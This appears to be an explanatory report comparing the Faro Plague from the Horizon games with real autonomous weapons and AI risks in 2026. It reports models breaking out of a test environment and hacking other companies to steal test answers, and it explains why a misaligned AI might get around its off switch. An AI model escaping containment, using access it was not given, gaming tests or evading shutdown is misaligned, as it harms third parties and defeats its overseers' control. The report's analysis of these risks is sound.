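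His buyers had more power than his staff, since they could have refused to pay for an army that nobody could recall. According to Horizon Wiki, the line appealed to the military market, and customers deployed it soon after its debut. Governments were among those customers, and they had other reasons to stay on good terms with Faro. His company had helped a secret government project to stabilise the Yellowstone supervolcano, and his in-game biography calls him "a major voice in politics, culture, and international affairs". Many others therefore share the blame, though this doesn't make Faro less responsible.

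The remaining dispute is over whether the loss of control was an accident. Nothing suggests that Faro wanted the glitch that began it, or could have predicted it. What followed was much easier to foresee. He had set out to ensure that only a swarm's owner could stop it, so nobody could stop a swarm that ignored its owner. The robots also learned and adapted after every battle, which gave the company another reason to expect untested behaviour. Sobeck worked out the consequences within a day of her meeting with Faro.

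Faro later insisted on a kill switch for GAIA because, as BreezeWiki explains, he had learned that an autonomous tool could depart from its intended purpose, a risk he could have considered before he sold the first Chariot.

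## How closely the Faro Plague resembles the risks of real AI

Some features of Faro's weapons have real counterparts, including the one that sounds most far-fetched. The plant-burning military robot that Condis mentions was under development eight years before the first game came out. Most of the other parallels below are this report's own, and the engineers, diplomats and AI executives involved were not talking about Faro.

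### A robot that burns plants

Robotic Technology Incorporated designed the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Like Faro's, the company wanted a machine that did not depend on supply lines. In a press release quoted in Opinio Juris' *Don’t Worry, the Biomass-Eating Robot Will be Vegetarian* (2009), EATR's makers described a vehicle that could carry out long missions without anyone refuelling it.

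Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* describes a design in which sensors would pick out wood, grass and leaves, and a robotic arm would load them into a combustion chamber. The heat would drive an engine that charged a battery pack, which would power the robot when it found nothing to burn. By contrast, Faro's robots were supposed to burn living matter only in an emergency.

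By July 2009 the engine maker, Cyclone Power Technologies, had the furnace working. According to Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet*, it produced enough steam to run a 16-horsepower (about 12-kilowatt) engine. Fueling it would have been harder. If the engine turned a tenth of the heat into useful work, which is only a guess, it would need roughly 27 kilograms of dry wood for each hour at full power, and more if the wood was green. A robot that has to gather that much fuel has little time left to fight. The fictional swarm avoids this problem by having its smaller robots forage for the Horus.

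EATR's makers denied a Fox News report that the robot could burn human bodies, adding that desecrating the dead is a war crime. But a furnace that burns wood can also burn flesh, so the robot would have to rely on its sensors and software to burn only plants, and the companies had not yet worked out how it would tell plants from animals. Faro's emergencies-only rule was a similar restriction, and it failed.

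EATR's makers planned a demonstration for April 2010 and said they had enough money to continue into 2011, some of it from the defence contractor Elbit Systems of America. CTSM, a University of Maryland research centre whose laboratory worked on the prototype, described a later commercial phase with help from Elbit and Boeing. It is unclear how the project ended, and there is no sign that any army fielded the robot.

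### Autonomous weapons in 2026

Weapons in service have far less independence than a Chariot swarm, though some can attack without a person approving each shot. Naval guns such as the American Phalanx shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target through the end of an attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. People decide in advance what kinds of target these machines may attack. The machines also run out of fuel or ammunition, and none can build a replacement.

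The ordinary laws of war cover such weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. Six days earlier, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028.

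The countries that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November. Nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. The United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate one, and the conference agreed only to begin drafting an "instrument" to regulate autonomous weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Both descriptions can be right, because countries can start drafting without promising to be bound by the text.

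Even the proposed ban would address only part of Faro's mistake, because a rule about who gives the order to fire is of limited use if the weapon no longer responds to orders. Faro's customers also needed a rule that somebody must always be able to call the weapon off.

### Copying and hijacking

A swarm that builds itself out of metal is still fiction, partly because robots need computer chips and only a handful of very large factories make advanced ones. Software is much easier to copy, because an AI model is a set of files that will run on any computer powerful enough. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves when tested in controlled conditions, but were unlikely to manage it unaided in real ones.

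The Chariot robots' ability to seize other machines has a closer match in real AI. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the models found an unknown security flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs.

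Like the swarm, the models broke into other people's computers without anyone telling them to. The resemblance ends there, because there is no evidence that they used those computers to multiply, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself.

### A control fault and an unintended aim

The Faro Plague begins with what Blizzard Watch calls "the Glitch", after which some robots no longer respond to outside commands. A lorry with a jammed accelerator has a similar problem. It keeps doing what it was doing and the driver can no longer stop it, even though it has not acquired a goal.

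Researchers who worry about advanced AI usually worry about a different problem, misalignment. Nolan defines it as the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that don't show until the system has more autonomy or ability. A misaligned AI could receive every order perfectly. Developers train modern models, partly by rewarding good results, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a model may learn to pursue something that only partly overlaps with what they wanted. OpenAI's escaped models are a small example. Nothing suggests that they had lost contact with OpenAI. They were trying to score well on a test, which was close to what OpenAI wanted, but they did it by hacking.

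A control fault is easier to detect and fix than misalignment. Operators learn that a swarm ignores commands the first time they issue one. A misaligned system might obey for years, as long as obedience doesn't conflict with its aims, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it is safe. An override would fix a control fault unless the fault had also disabled the override. It is less reliable against misalignment because a system can achieve almost any aim better if nobody switches it off, which may give a capable AI a reason to get around its override.

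A defender of the parable could reply that the games never explain the glitch. According to Blizzard Watch, when people tried to cut off the robots' power, the robots adapted and found new ways to fuel themselves. Faro's company had built them to refuel, repair themselves and multiply to win battles for a customer. They kept doing all of this after they no longer had a customer, which looks much like pursuing an aim that nobody intended.

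This reading is possible, but the word "glitch" still encourages players to expect that a dangerous AI will look broken. HEPHAESTUS, the machine-building program in the sequel, is a better example of misalignment. It works very well but pursues its own goals, and it locks out the people who are supposed to control it.

### Which warnings carry over

The lesson about the missing override applies to both kinds of failure, though an override wouldn't completely solve the second. After the July break-in, OpenAI could still deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model involved. A company that has published a model for anyone to download can't do that, because it doesn't control the copies. Publishing a model is probably the nearest thing in current AI to selling a robot army without a back door. The match is far from exact, since a downloaded model can't stop its owner from deleting it, and publication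 lets outside experts look for faults that the company missed.

Real AI could also grow faster than people can respond, although what grows is different. Many AI researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors and each generation builds the next one faster. Staff at several leading AI companies raised this concern in a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn of progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and say that society may need "the option to buy time". Sobeck did not have that option, because the swarm's spread limited how long she had.

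The letter's signatories concede that it is hard to predict how much AI will speed up AI research. The swarm's growth was easier to forecast because Sobeck could calculate how fast its factories built new robots. AI research also needs chips, electricity and time-consuming experiments, any of which could slow it down. The Faro Plague shows why a late response to exponential growth fails, but it is not evidence that AI will grow that way.

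The parable is a poor guide to what an AI disaster would look like. Faro's machines are weapons from the start and obviously dangerous, while most of the AI systems that worry researchers are general-purpose products that people like and use at work. The Faro Plague also leaves out deliberate misuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists cyberattacks and biological weapons among the dangers, and in those cases the AI might do exactly what its user asked.

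### Faro and the AI companies of 2026

Nobody restrained Faro. AI companies in 2026 hear objections from their own staff, and governments sometimes get in their way.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, and did not want a pause.

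Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, went further in September. He resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, not fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Unlike Sobeck, who founded a rival firm, he left the industry.

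The two resignations also drew very different reactions. Faro sued Sobeck for years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace AI development as a whole. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might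 then build powerful AI first.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published the company's own proposal. *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it exceeds people. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

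Some of the restraint on real AI companies comes from governments. Nolan reports that, during the summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. In the games, by contrast, governments appear mostly as Faro's customers.

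### Whether the warnings count

On a favourable view, these builders are very unlike Faro. They describe the danger in public, ask for laws that would bind them, and promote people who say alarming things about the builders' products. Faro did not want to admit what his robots had done even when everyone was about to die.

Real AI companies have a better excuse than Faro for carrying on. Axios likens their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down rather than race, but each gains by going faster whatever its rivals do, so they all race unless someone can enforce an agreement. Stanciuc similarly calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy. Faro was already a trillionaire and did not face this dilemma.

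Critics reply that it is easy to warn of danger while continuing to build. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside the companies would stay independent. If they earn a fraction of what company staff earn, they will end up applying for jobs there, and if the industry funds matching salaries, they will depend on its money. He compares this to the relationship between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, and argues that bank supervisors work only because governments require them.

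Karpf was responding to Amodei's September essay. In the November sequel, Amodei now asks for legislation, which answers part of the objection but not Karpf's complaint that Amodei favours rules that would give Anthropic an advantage.

OpenAI's proposal is easier to criticise. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since a movable limit can still constrain a company if someone else decides when it moves. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to companies that did not.

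The real builders look worse than Faro in one respect. He seems not to have understood what he was selling, while Hubinger gives odds of human extinction and stays at his job. Amodei would answer that careful builders can reduce the risk, because its size depends on how people build AI. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders cannot test that promise in advance.

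The pauses at OpenAI are better evidence than any essay, because the company had to give something up to make them. Altman said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, and the company reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from another closed environment. Both pauses came after an escape, much as Faro tried to regain control only after losing it, but OpenAI could still switch its models off.
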